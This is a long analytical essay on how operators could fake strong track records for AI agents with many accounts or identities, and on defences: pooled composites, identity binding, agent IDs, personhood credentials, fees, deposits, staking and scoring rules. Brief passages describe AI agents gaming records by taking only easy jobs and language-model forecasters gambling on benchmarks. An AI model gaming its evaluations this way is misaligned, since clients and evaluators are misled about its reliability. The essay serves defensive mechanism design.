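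The rule also covers failures. AnalystPrep's *Composites* explains that when a client leaves, the closed account's past results stay in the composite. A firm that closes a whole composite must keep it on a list for at least five years, and any prospective client can ask for that list and for a report on any composite on it. The standards apply to the whole firm, so it can't claim compliance for only its best composites.

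Suppose an operator runs 1,000 trading agents that guess at random whether a price will go up or down, and each makes ten calls. The best agent will almost certainly have nine or ten right. The composite record of all 1,000 agents will have about 5,000 right out of 10,000, with a standard error of 50. If the agents were instead right 60% of the time, the composite would show about 6,000, which is 20 standard errors higher. A client who sees the composite can therefore easily tell an operator whose agents are guessing from one whose agents are right 60% of the time.

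Pooling works only if it includes all of the operator's agents. The next table shows what happens if the operator of the 1,000 guessing agents splits them among companies that look unrelated, then advertises the company with the best composite.

| Companies | Agents in each | Best company's composite, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% of 10,000 calls |
| 10 | 100 | 52% of 1,000 calls |
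| 100 | 10 | 62% of 100 calls |
| 1,000 | 1 | 96% of 10 calls |

An operator with ten companies gains almost nothing, but one with a hundred can show a composite that a single company of guessers would match only about once in a hundred tries. An operator therefore needs dozens of convincing false identities to defeat the rule. Without pooling, it would need only dozens of accounts.

The rule would need changes to work for agents. It only requires fee-paying accounts to be included, so an operator could test agents without clients and leave out the results. An agent version would have to cover unpaid trials or ignore all results from before the operator registered the agent. How jobs are weighted also matters. If an agent completes 9,999 one-dollar jobs and fails one worth $100,000, its success rate is 99.99% if every job counts equally but only 9% if jobs count by value, which is closer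 to weighting accounts by the money in them.

Compliance with GIPS is voluntary, and so is having an outside firm verify it. Investment firms comply because many clients expect it. Agent operators will have little reason to pool their records until clients or marketplaces refuse to deal with those who don't.

### Principal binding

A pooled record requires somebody to know which agents have the same operator. Principal binding links each agent to a person or company that answers for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which calls this identity binding, divides it into two steps, checking a legal identity and attaching it to the agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it when someone has a legal claim, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

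Platforms have their own reasons to want this. The paper cites a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts. Gatta and colleagues point out that a platform can already demand verified payment details or business credentials and exclude anyone who misbehaves.

If the check is sound, principal binding proves that a particular legal person has accepted responsibility for an agent, and it lets the intermediary see which other agents the same person has accepted responsibility for. It doesn't prove that this person controls the agent. An operator can pay people to register agents in their names, use stolen documents or set up shell companies. Reid and colleagues also describe Sybil attacks in which the attacker compromises existing agents instead of creating new ones. Each compromised agent is correctly bound to its honest owner, so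 the binding doesn't prevent the attack.

Reid and colleagues also report that the technical standards are mature but no widely trusted body issues credentials for agents. Commercial platforms can identify the agents they host, but nobody does this for agents that people run on their own computers. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult because, without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it. Reid and colleagues hope for an equivalent of Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, which software can do automatically, and finding out who controls a company takes much more work.

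Arbel and colleagues propose a stronger form of binding called the "A-corp", a company run by AI agents and owned by identifiable people. Each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on a public record. This would deal with secret sales of identities. It would help against survivorship attacks only if clients could look up all the A-corps that one person owns. Otherwise, an owner could set up a thousand and advertise the one with the best track record.

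### Agent IDs

Chan and colleagues propose IDs that work like an aircraft's tail number, which leads to its maintenance and accident history. Each agent's ID has an identifier and attributes, such as documentation of the system, past incidents, and links to any agents that created the agent or that it created. If one agent launches a hundred others to make scam calls, investigators could follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

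A verifiable ID proves that the stated issuer wrote it, that nobody altered it on the way, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. If any of these checks is missing, an attacker can forge an ID or attach an honest agent's ID to a different agent. Even a verifiable ID can contain mistakes. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's published documentation. Owners can also lend their IDs, although a borrower might damage the lender's reputation.

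An ID system that links agents only when one created another is open to survivorship attacks. If an operator starts a thousand agents by hand, their IDs show no connection. A user can also escape a session's history by copying the conversation into a new session. To pool the results, whoever runs the ID system would have to record the user as well as the agent, which requires principal binding.

### Personhood credentials

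A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) sets two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and the holder uses a different pseudonym at each online service, so that nobody can link the pseudonyms even if the services and the issuer collude. A government could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number. Issuers rely on steps that software can't perform, such as appearing in person.

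On a single marketplace, this would make whitewashing much harder. A banned operator who came back with the same credential would get the same pseudonym, and the marketplace could pool all the agents under it without learning the operator's name. But the privacy guarantee prevents pooling across marketplaces. An operator could run one agent on each of 20 marketplaces and advertise the best, and nobody could connect it with the other 19.

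Each issuer limits a person to one credential, so someone with credentials from three issuers could hold three accounts on a marketplace that accepts all three. People can also rent out their credentials. An operator who wants a thousand identities must find a thousand willing people, which is possible but costs far more than opening a thousand wallets.

A credential for people also can't show that two agents are distinct. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that proofs of personhood don't carry over to AI agents, which have no body and cost almost nothing to duplicate. It suggests that a uniqueness test for agents might use model fingerprints, deposits or statements from operators, and finds that no current standard guarantees that agents can be counted as distinct. A personhood credential is therefore more useful for limiting operators than for counting their agents.

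### Payment schemes already in use

The clearest deployed examples of binding in 2026 are in payments. According to Reid and colleagues, when an agent buys something through Mastercard's Agent Pay, the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can each tell that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar systems over the same period. Because the agent uses a bank-issued card, these systems can build on the bank's existing identity checks.

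Schemes that link agents to payment cards prove that a purchase came from an agent with access to a particular card account. A thief who takes over the account could still authorise an agent, and the link to a card is not evidence that the agent does its job well. The schemes also identify agents that buy, whereas the track records that most need pooling belong to agents that sell their services.

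### Objections to pooling

Tying agents to people threatens privacy. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns of data breaches, threats to personal safety and harm to whistleblowers, and Chan and colleagues add that governments could force companies to reveal users. Clients need to know how all of an operator's comparable agents performed, but not who the operator is, so an intermediary can partly address these risks by publishing the results under a pseudonym. The intermediary would still hold a list of operators' identities that could be stolen or seized, so it should create one only where the stakes justify it. Chan and colleagues would concentrate IDs where agents make large payments or contact people, and would let agents without IDs keep some access.

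People without official documents may be unable to register. Adler and colleagues list fair access among the problems any credential system must manage, and they favour several issuers, some of which could rely on social connections or biometrics instead of government papers. More issuers would let more people in, but each additional one could also give an attacker another identity. A marketplace has to choose between excluding some honest people and tolerating a few extra accounts per person. The composite table suggests that these extra accounts do little harm if each one has to carry a large pool.

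Large firms will benefit from pooling because they have more results to pool. By the rule of three, an operator with 100 clean jobs can rule out only failure rates above about 3%, while one with 10,000 can rule out rates above 0.03%. This advantage is partly deserved, since the larger record is stronger evidence. New firms can claim GIPS compliance once they meet its requirements and have results to report, without waiting five years. But a large firm shouldn't be able to lend its record to an untested product, as a single pool for all its work would allow.

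A single pool can also hide bad agents behind good ones. Suppose an operator's agents complete 9,900 translation jobs with a 1% failure rate and 100 medical-billing jobs with a 30% failure rate. The pooled failure rate is 1.3%, which would badly mislead a hospital. Zhang and colleagues warn that one overall score lets agents carry a reputation earned in one field into another where they haven't earned it.

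Separate composites for each kind of work solve this, but they bring back the original problem if the operator can define them after seeing the results. With 50 small composites, one is likely to look good by luck. The GIPS handbook forbids firms to change their policies retroactively just to improve their results. An agent registry could enforce a similar rule by making operators assign each agent to a composite before its first job.

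Within a composite, clients can still give an agent credit for its own results. Suppose an operator's comparable agents succeed in 90% of jobs, and their true success rates vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If one of them has succeeded in all of its 50 jobs, the best estimate of its true rate gives the agent's own record a weight of

0.03² / (0.03² + 0.9 × 0.1/50) = 1/3,

and the pool a weight of 2/3, which comes to about 93%. After 500 jobs without a failure, the agent's own record would get a weight of 5/6, and the estimate would rise to about 98%. If the agents were exact copies doing the same kind of work, their true rates would not vary at all, and the estimate would stay at 90% however well one copy had done.

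This calculation requires an estimate of how much the agents' true abilities vary. Clients can also use a complete pool to make that estimate, because it includes the failures.

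## Charging for new identities: newcomers' dues, fees and deposits

Pooling an operator's results fails if the operator can get dozens of convincing false identities, and in many agent markets nobody checks identities. Such a marketplace can still discourage operators from creating new identities by treating newcomers poorly at first, charging an entry fee, or requiring a deposit that the operator loses if the agent fails.

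### Newcomers' dues

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how cooperation changes when new names are free. In each period, players from a large population meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. After each period, a fixed share of the players leaves and the same number of new players arrives.

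Everyone can see what each name has done. But before any period, a player can take a new name for free, and nobody can then tell that player from a genuine newcomer.

If names were permanent, a simple rule would sustain cooperation: cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and cheat anyone who broke it. This rule fails when names are free, because a player can cheat, change names and be treated as a newcomer. The players could instead agree that a single act of cheating ends cooperation for everybody. That threat would deter cheating if players never made mistakes, but Friedman and Resnick assume that they occasionally do, for example by pressing the wrong key. In a large population, somebody makes a mistake in almost every period, so cooperation would collapse at once.

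What survives the mistakes is an arrangement in which newcomers pay dues. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes cheats. Suppose that 10% of players leave each period, and that established players cheat newcomers with probability *q*. Someone who cheats gains 1 point now and has a 90% chance of still being in the game next period, under a new name. Nine times out of ten this "newcomer" then meets an established player and, if cheated, gets −1 instead of 1. Otherwise it meets another newcomer and misses the chance to gain a point by cheating them. The expected cost of changing names is therefore

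0.9 × *q* × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.71*q*.

This has to be at least 1 to deter cheating, so established players must cheat about 58% of the newcomers they meet. A newcomer loses about one point this way on average, and later gets half of it back by cheating others.

If a share *d* of the players leaves each period and mistakes are very rare, the average payoff is 1 − *d*/(2 − *d*), compared with 1 under full cooperation. The loss is about 5% when *d* is 10% and 14% when *d* is 25%. Distrust of newcomers thus reduces payoffs only a little in a stable community, but it would reduce them more in a market where operators constantly launch and drop agents.

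People already impose such dues on newcomers. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a newcomer's check to clear before sending the goods, and traders of Magic cards who expected the person without a reputation to send their card first. The operator of a new agent might similarly have to work at a discount or accept payment late.

### Why no other arrangement does much better

Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than newcomers' dues when names are free, the population is large, and mistakes are rare but do happen. An equilibrium is an arrangement in which no player can gain by acting differently.

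The proof starts from the fact that an established name must be worth enough more than a new one to keep players from cheating and coming back as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create this gap is for established players to cheat newcomers, because they gain part of what newcomers lose. Starting newcomers with small stakes and raising them slowly would waste more, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

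The players have to impose dues on newcomers all the time, though it would be fairer to mistreat newcomers only after a period in which somebody had deliberately cheated. A large population always makes some mistakes, and one more act of cheating hardly changes the total, so the players cannot tell when cheating has occurred.

The theorem is about conduct rather than skill, because every player in the model is able to cooperate and only chooses whether to do so. Dues high enough to make whitewashing unprofitable may therefore be too low to stop an operator from launching a thousand agents and keeping the luckiest.

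### Entry fees and names that cannot be replaced

Friedman and Resnick's simplest remedy is to replace the dues with an entry fee for each name. If the marketplace shares out the fees among existing participants, a typical player gets the money back over time, but those who stay only briefly do not, and others may stay on just to collect the payments. If the marketplace keeps the fees, some people who would have behaved well will not join.

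An entry fee large enough to deter rich players from cheating can keep poor players out. Suppose rich players care a hundred times less about a unit of money than poor players do, and 10% of players leave each period, so that a lifetime of cooperation is worth 10 points. To deter a rich player from cheating for a gain of 1 point, the fee has to be about 111 units. That is equivalent to losing about 1.1 points for the rich player but 111 for a poor one, so no poor player would pay it to gain 10 points from cooperating.

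Friedman and Resnick preferred a name that cannot be replaced. An intermediary would issue each person at most one special identifier per community, without learning which identifier the person received. They compare the cryptography to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it inside and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. Ordinary names would remain available, but other players would distrust them, so anyone who meant to behave well would choose the special identifier, and newcomers would not have to pay dues or fees.

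Personhood credentials are a recent version of this idea, and both are weaker when people use borrowed identities. Where no such issuer exists, the marketplace has to charge for new identities and decide how much.

### The price that stops a survivorship attack

Suppose that an agent with an impressive record is worth R to its operator, and that an unfit agent reaches that record with probability α, the false-pass rate. Each attempt then brings in αR on average and costs the entry fee *c*. For an operator who only wants to make money, attempts stop being worthwhile when

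*c* > αR.

If R is $10,000 and α is 1%, the fee has to exceed $100. The operator needs 100 attempts on average to get one lucky agent, so at $100 each it would pay $10,000 for something worth $10,000. The fee works even if nobody knows how many agents the operator has launched, whereas the statistical corrections for luck all require that number.

Honest operators pay too. If a fit agent passes with probability β = 0.8, its operator needs 1.25 attempts on average and pays $125 per success.

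A deposit is cheaper for them. Suppose the operator puts up an amount D, gets it back if the agent passes and loses it if the agent fails. An attempt with an unfit agent gains αR on average and loses (1 − α)D, so the deposit deters when

D > αR/(1 − α).

With the same figures, the deposit comes to about $101, nearly the same as the fee. But a fit agent fails only 20% of the time, so the deposit costs its operator an average of about $20 per attempt, or $25 per success, plus the interest on $101 while the test runs.

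The table gives the minimum fee and deposit for R = $10,000 and β = 0.8, and what each costs an honest operator.

| False-pass rate α | Fee | Deposit | Honest cost per success, with the fee | Honest cost per success, with the deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | $1,111 | $1,250 | $278 |
| 1% | $100 | $101 | $125 | $25 |
| 0.1% | $10 | $10 | $12.50 | $2.50 |
| 0.01% | $1 | $1 | $1.25 | $0.25 |

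Longer tests can replace higher fees. For the forecaster who is right 60% of the time, extending the test from about 250 calls to about 520 cuts α, the chance that an unfit agent passes, from 1% to 0.01%, and cuts the fee from $100 to $1. The longer test is cheaper overall if the 270 extra calls cost less than about 37 cents each. If a new identity costs one cent, a $10,000 prize is safe only when fewer than one unfit agent in a million passes.

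Fees and deposits deter an operator only if it pays before it knows the results, so the marketplace has to ignore anything an agent did before the payment. With a deposit, withdrawing must also count as failing, or the operator will withdraw each losing agent before the test ends and get its deposit back.

A deposit also needs somebody to decide who has failed. Friedman and Resnick saw this as a reason to prefer fees, which require no judge. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, allows for a judge who misses some cheats. Its system catches about 80% of cheats and confiscates only a third of the deposit, so the deposit has to be about 3.8 times what an agent could gain by cheating.

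The same proposal sets a registration deposit at 10% of the job's value, so that an attacker with ten Sybil agents would have to lock up the full value. But if the attacker gets all the deposits back after a month, they cost only the lost interest, which is about $40 for a $10,000 job at 5% a year.

### How an unskilled manager builds a steady record

The price formula works well when α is small. In finance, an unskilled manager can make α very large with only one fund. *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) proved that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone.

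*The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), an earlier version of their work, explains the trick with an invented manager called Oz. Oz raises $100 million and sells 111 contracts at the fair price of $100,000 each. Each contract pays the buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% chance, such as a big rise in the share index, happens within the year. Oz puts all the money, about $111 million, into government bills that yield 4%, so the fund can always pay what it owes.

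In nine years out of ten the event does not happen, and the fund grows to $115.5 million. In the tenth it pays out $111 million and leaves investors with about $4.5 million. Oz charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above 4%. The chance of five good years in a row is 59%, and Oz can expect to earn more than $19 million in fees over that time. If the fund crashes, Oz can open another one under a new name.

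More generally, a manager has a 1/X chance of showing total growth of X times what a safe investment would have returned. The method is to make a series of fair bets that nearly always win a little and otherwise lose everything. Beating the safe return by 3% a year for ten years means X = 1.03¹⁰, or 1.34, so a manager with no skill succeeds 74% of the time. The same manager has a 39% chance of beating it by 10% a year over the same period.

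Under the price formula, a false-pass rate of 74% would require an entry fee of 74% of the prize, or a deposit of 2.9 times the prize. Foster and Young showed why the deposit is not a good solution, even though a skilled manager who always passes would never lose it.

Suppose the ten-year record earns a manager $10 million in fees. To deter the unskilled manager, the deposit must be about $29 million, so that a 26% chance of losing it offsets a 74% chance of winning $10 million. The skilled manager's $29 million earns only the safe return while it is locked away. If the manager invested it personally and beat the safe return by 3% a year, it would earn an extra 34% over ten years, or about $10 million. This equals the fees, so the skilled manager gains nothing by opening the fund either.

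The two amounts are equal for any choice of figures. Both the unskilled and the skilled manager stay away if the deposit exceeds the fees divided by X − 1. Any penalty that keeps out unskilled managers who care only about expected profit therefore keeps out the skilled ones too.

Other remedies did little better. If managers receive a fifth of the excess return only at the end of ten years, and the safe investment doubles over that time, an unskilled manager of a $100 million fund still has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million. Requiring managers to invest in their own funds fails because they can take opposite positions elsewhere. According to Foster and Young, it would help if managers disclosed their positions and strategies. Investors could then see that Oz's income came from selling contracts against a rare event, and would not mistake it for skill.

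### Agents whose failures are rare and severe

An AI agent can have the same pattern of results as Oz's fund without anyone planning it. Suppose an agent that maintains company databases destroys one in every 1,000 jobs, doing $50,000 of damage each time. It has a 90% chance of completing 100 jobs without an accident. If that record is worth $10,000, the entry fee would have to exceed $9,000 and the deposit $95,000. An agent with one accident in 10,000 jobs would complete 100 jobs safely 99% of the time, so a clean record hardly distinguishes the two agents, and no entry price can make up for that.

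Charging for accidents makes more sense than charging for identities. Suppose the operator earns $20 per job and, for as long as the agent works, must keep a $50,000 deposit from which clients can recover their losses. The dangerous agent causes an average of $50 of damage per job, so its operator loses money and withdraws the agent. The safer agent causes an average of $5 of damage per job and remains profitable, before counting the cost of tying up the deposit. Clients do not need to see the agent's track record for this to work, although an insurer who put up the deposit for the operator would want to.

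Foster and Young's result depends on a skilled manager being able to earn unusual returns on the deposit itself. A trading agent's operator can do that, but skill at maintaining databases does not help anyone invest $50,000. For most agents, the deposit costs only the ordinary interest it would have earned, so the result does not apply and penalties can separate good agents from bad ones.

Disclosure also carries over, because a client who can read the agent's logs can check whether it makes a backup before deleting anything. After 100 jobs without an accident, that check is more informative than the clean record.

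### Numerai's staking

The hedge fund Numerai has for years used deposits to guard against lucky predictions. It publishes disguised financial data, which outside data scientists use to build models that predict share returns. The fund trades on a combination of their predictions. They can stake NMR, Numerai's own cryptocurrency, on their models. A good score earns more NMR, and a bad one destroys part of the stake.

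Numerai's *Staking* explains that random submissions will sometimes score well by luck, so the fund gives weight only to predictions backed with money. Under rules changed in November 2026, a stake can earn up to 200% or lose up to 100%, depending on the model's scores over 60 days. Numerai destroys lost stakes instead of keeping them, so it has no reason to fail honest contestants, whereas a registry that kept forfeited deposits would profit whenever it failed an agent.

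Numerai seems to have introduced staking partly because of multiple accounts. Foresight Institute's *Staking, Signals, and Other Techniques for Intelligence Coordination*, a summary of a talk by Numerai's founder Richard Craib, reports that someone created thousands of accounts in the early days and flooded the contest with random signals, hoping to get lucky. Craib presented staking as the response.

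*Numeraire* (Craib, Bradway and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the token, gives another reason for staking. It was meant to stop contestants from overfitting, which means adjusting a model until it fits old data by chance. The paper does not mention extra accounts, so the evidence that they motivated staking is a summary of what the founder said later. The two problems are closely related, though, since a thousand random accounts and a thousand adjustments by one person can both produce a lucky score on the same data.

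The original rule followed the same logic as the deposit formula. Contestants staked tokens to win a fixed sum in dollars, and lost the tokens if their model did no better on new data than always answering 50%. In the paper's example, one contestant stakes 10,000 tokens to win $2,000 and loses them all. Staking pays only if the chance of success times the prize is greater than the chance of failure times the value of the stake.

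Numerai scores models that have no stake, so anybody can build a track record for free. Numerai's *FAQ* states that a model's score history is permanent, but a contestant can start again with a new model. An operator could therefore run a thousand random models without staking and keep the one with the best history. This would not fool the fund, which gives unstaked models no weight and pays only for scores earned after the operator stakes.

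Outsiders have less protection. Some contestants sell their predictions on NumerBay, an independent marketplace, and Numerai does not vet what they sell. An unstaked record costs the seller nothing to produce, so a buyer should count only the results from rounds in which the seller had money at stake.

Craib also said in the talk that the models with the largest stakes tend to perform best. This is weaker evidence for staking than it sounds, because large stakes are partly a result of past success. Successful models earn more NMR, which their owners can stake again.

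Numerai has also planned something like newcomers' dues. From November 14, 2026, it was scheduled to reduce payouts for models with high churn, a measure of how much their predictions change between rounds. A model with no history is assigned the highest churn, so it would keep only about 0.025% of any payout while still taking its full losses. A newcomer can avoid this by first submitting without a stake for a while, which takes time instead of money.

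### Rich attackers, poor newcomers and an unknown prize

Friedman and Resnick's rich players could ignore a fee because cheating gave them points, which they valued for their own sake. But wealth doesn't help an operator who runs a survivorship attack for profit. If each attempt costs $100 and returns $90 on average, a rich operator loses $10 per attempt just as a poor one does, and loses more by trying more often. Wealth matters when the attacker wants something other than money. A competitor or a hostile government might value access to a company's systems at $1 million, and with α at 1%, deterring them would take a fee of more than $10,000, which few honest operators would pay.

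Passing the test may be worth much less to an honest operator with little money than to a fraudster, who plans to steal from clients as well as charge them. With a fee of αR, an honest operator will enter only if a pass is worth more than αR/β. In the main example this threshold is $125, so the fee excludes only people who would gain less than an eightieth of what the fraudster would. If α were 20%, it would exclude everyone who would gain less than a quarter of what the fraudster would. A poor test therefore harms small operators by raising the fee and making certificates worth less.

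Honest operators also need the money in advance. A deposit that costs an honest operator $25 per success still requires $101 in cash, and someone with several agents in testing needs several times that. Designs that adjust penalties to reputation do not avoid this burden. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) studies operators who stake money on running AI models correctly. In its design, the penalty for cheating depends partly on a starting value that the system assigns to every newcomer. Setting this value high enough makes it unprofitable to restart under a new identity, but it also raises an honest newcomer's possible losses.

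R is the hardest quantity to estimate because it depends on how many clients will see the record, how much they will entrust to the agent and how long a fraud would last. If a marketplace charges $100 because it estimates R at $10,000, but R is $100,000, an attacker makes an average profit of $900 per attempt. A marketplace that considers only its own clients will also charge too little if operators can show the same record elsewhere.

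Gatta and colleagues avoid having to estimate R in advance by making the deposit proportional to the business an agent handles. Take the earlier example of an agent that earns a 5% fee, can steal 50% of the business and pays $2,000 to start afresh. With $100,000 of business per period, and if locking up money costs 1% per period, their formula gives a deposit of about 43%:

(0.50 − 0.05 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.43.

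The 0.02 is the $2,000 restart cost as a share of the business. This deposit removes the immediate gain from stealing, not counting the cost of good work or any future fees the agent would give up. It costs an honest agent about $430 of the $5,000 it earns. Gatta and colleagues point out that such costs also make honest work less attractive and can change how much effort an agent puts into it.

A proportional deposit works only if somebody can observe how much business the agent handles. An agent with access to a client's bank account or source code can also do damage worth far more than the amount it invoices. A marketplace can cap R by limiting what an agent can access, and then calculate a price.

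## Forecasting contests and scoring rules that extra accounts cannot exploit

A marketplace that charges for new identities has to estimate how much a good record is worth to a cheat. It could skip that estimate if its scoring rule gave operators no advantage from opening a second account. Researchers have looked for such rules mainly in forecasting contests, where entrants state the probability of a future event and the organisers score them once the outcome is known.

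### Proper scoring rules

A common way to score a probability forecast is the quadratic rule. A forecast *y* earns

1 − (*y* − *x*)²,

where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes that the event has probability *p* and reports *y* can expect a score of

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*y* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero only when *y* equals *p*. A forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely expects a score of 0.84 from reporting 80% and 0.80 from reporting 100%. This scoring rule is proper, meaning that reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. Without the square it would not be proper, because the same forecaster would expect 0.68 from reporting 80% and 0.80 from reporting 100%.

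Organisers can undermine a proper scoring rule by the way they combine scores. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this flaw at Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that weighted each forecast by the share of the question's life it covered. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of two weeks, and the question otherwise stays open for a year. A forecast for those two weeks gets full weight if the event happens but a weight of only 2/52 if it doesn't, so a forecast that was too high incurs little penalty. A forecaster who believes 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 74% for those two weeks.

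Ranking forecasters by their average score also rewards them for avoiding uncertain questions if they can choose which ones to answer. A forecaster who loses 0.09 points per question on average should skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. An AI agent can improve its track record in the same way by accepting only easy jobs.

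A proper scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy for a single account, but it doesn't limit the number of accounts. If an organiser pays every account $100 times its score, a second account with the same forecasts doubles the payment. A single prize for the top score removes the incentive to copy, since an exact copy can only tie with the original, but it creates a worse incentive.

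### Why a prize for the top score rewards gambling

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, which is a 20% chance by their own estimate. If they report 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which raises their estimated chance of winning to 80%. Witkowski and colleagues credit Lichtendahl and Winkler with analysing this incentive in 2007, using a model in which two forecasters care about both their scores and coming first. In the model, wanting to come first typically leads forecasters to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

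A second account helps most when its forecast differs from the first account's. In the example, a forecaster with one account at 95% and another at 85% beats the rival's 90% whether or not the event happens. Two accounts at 80% would win no more often than one account at 80%. If the rival's forecast is unknown, accounts at 0% and 100% are the safe choice, because one of them will get a perfect score.

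A forecaster with two accounts can beat a better-informed forecaster with one. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) analyses a one-event contest between an informed forecaster and an uninformed one. Suppose the event's true probability is either 30% or 70%, and only the informed forecaster knows which. In equilibrium, the informed forecaster reports 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to the true probability, and the other picks 0% or 100% at random. The informed forecaster then wins 60% of the time. But if the uninformed forecaster enters both 0% and 100%, they win outright whenever the less likely outcome occurs (30% of the time) and tie for first otherwise. With ties split evenly, their chance of winning is 65%.

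Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, runs an annual competition to predict US college basketball games and allowed each participant two entries. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he modelled what rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

A single entrant gains more from distorting forecasts when the contest is short. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest of five questions with about 30 rivals. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities and reported them finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much better than the 10% an average entrant could expect. Distorting the forecast on one question raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. In contests with roughly ten or more questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

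Monroe and colleagues prove that even a long contest does not make every forecaster honest. Suppose a contest has 32 events, and one forecaster knows that each outcome they favour has a 90% chance, while all the rivals report 50%. Reporting 90% beats the rivals as long as fewer than 30% of the favoured outcomes fail to happen. Reporting 70% gives a worse score on average but wins as long as fewer than 40% fail. The forecaster loses about one contest in 1,200 by reporting 90%, and about one in 180,000 by reporting 70%. The gain is tiny, but a forecaster who wants only to win will report 70%, and the organiser will receive forecasts that are 20 percentage points too low.

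Monroe and colleagues show that two contestants will be roughly honest if both have a chance of winning and neither knows much about the other's forecasts. Extra accounts undermine the second condition, because an operator knows what its own accounts will report and can spread out their forecasts.

### Benchmarks for AI forecasters

Developers now compare many language models' forecasts on benchmarks that rank the models by score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that such benchmarks can reward gambling, because a single event may affect the answers to many questions. Their example is a forecaster predicting US politics before a presidential election.

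Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions that all depend on an election, and the election is a toss-up. Each question has a 90% chance of resolving "yes" if the first party wins and a 90% chance of resolving "no" if the other party wins. An honest model reports 50% on every question and scores 0.75. A model that assumes the first party will win reports 90% on every question. It scores about 0.91 if that party wins and 0.27 if it loses, for an average of 0.59. The second model is the worse forecaster, but it has an even chance of beating every honest model.

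An operator who can enter two variants, one favoring each party, is certain to have one that favored the winner of the election. Private testing on AI leaderboards would allow this without extra accounts. Even if nobody intends it, when many developers enter models with different political biases, the top model will probably be one whose bias happened to fit the election result.

Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models gamble in this way, since their forecasts are often inconsistent with one another. They suggest testing each model over several separate periods, with different starting dates, so that any one election affects only one of them. With three periods, a gambler has a one-in-eight chance of being right every time. This works against a single gambling model, but an operator with eight hidden variants can cover every combination of outcomes.

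### A lottery that makes honesty pay

Witkowski and colleagues looked for a way to award a single prize without rewarding exaggeration. They first proved that any such contest must choose its winner partly at random. Without randomness, a given forecast wins for some set of outcomes and loses for the rest. There are finitely many such sets but infinitely many possible forecasts, so some different forecasts must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster who believes one of these forecasts has no reason to report it rather than another.

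Their solution is a lottery called ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism). With *n* forecasters and one event, forecaster *i* wins with probability

*f*ᵢ = 1/*n* + (1/*n*) × [*R*(*y*ᵢ, *x*) − average of the other forecasters' scores],

where *R* is a proper scoring rule with values between 0 and 1, such as the quadratic rule. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which rises or falls according to how their score compares with the others'. The probabilities cannot be negative and always add up to 1.

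A forecaster cannot change the other forecasters' scores, so the only part of the formula they control is their own score, *R*. Because *R* is proper, reporting their true belief maximises its expected value, and with it their chance of winning. Honesty is therefore optimal, even if they think the others know more than they do.

Subtracting the others' scores matters. If the organiser instead divided each score by the total, a forecaster's share would depend on how well the others did in each outcome. For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 50% and faces a rival who reports 100% would win 71% of the time with an honest report and 74% of the time with a report of 80%.

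For several events, ELF averages the probabilities. A variant, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. It keeps forecasters honest if the events are independent and forecasters treat them that way. With enough events, it almost surely picks the most accurate forecaster. If there are ten forecasters and the best leads by 0.05 points per event, the bound in the proof requires about 340,000 events to guarantee a 90% chance of picking the best. Fewer might be enough in practice, but ordinary contests have nowhere near 340,000 events.

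### Why ELF sells tickets to extra accounts

ELF is not sybilproof. If ten equally good forecasters enter, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them adds 90 accounts with the same forecasts, that forecaster holds 91 of the 100 accounts and has a 91% chance of winning.

Accuracy hardly matters to someone with that many accounts. Suppose an attacker has *k* accounts with identical forecasts, there are *h* honest entrants, and the attacker's score is *d* points below the honest average. The attacker's total chance of winning is

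[*k*/(*k* + *h*)] × [1 − *hd*/(*k* + *h* − 1)].

An attacker with 91 accounts against nine honest entrants would win 83% of the time even if all its forecasts scored zero and the honest entrants' forecasts were perfect. It would have no chance of winning if it submitted the same forecasts from a single account.

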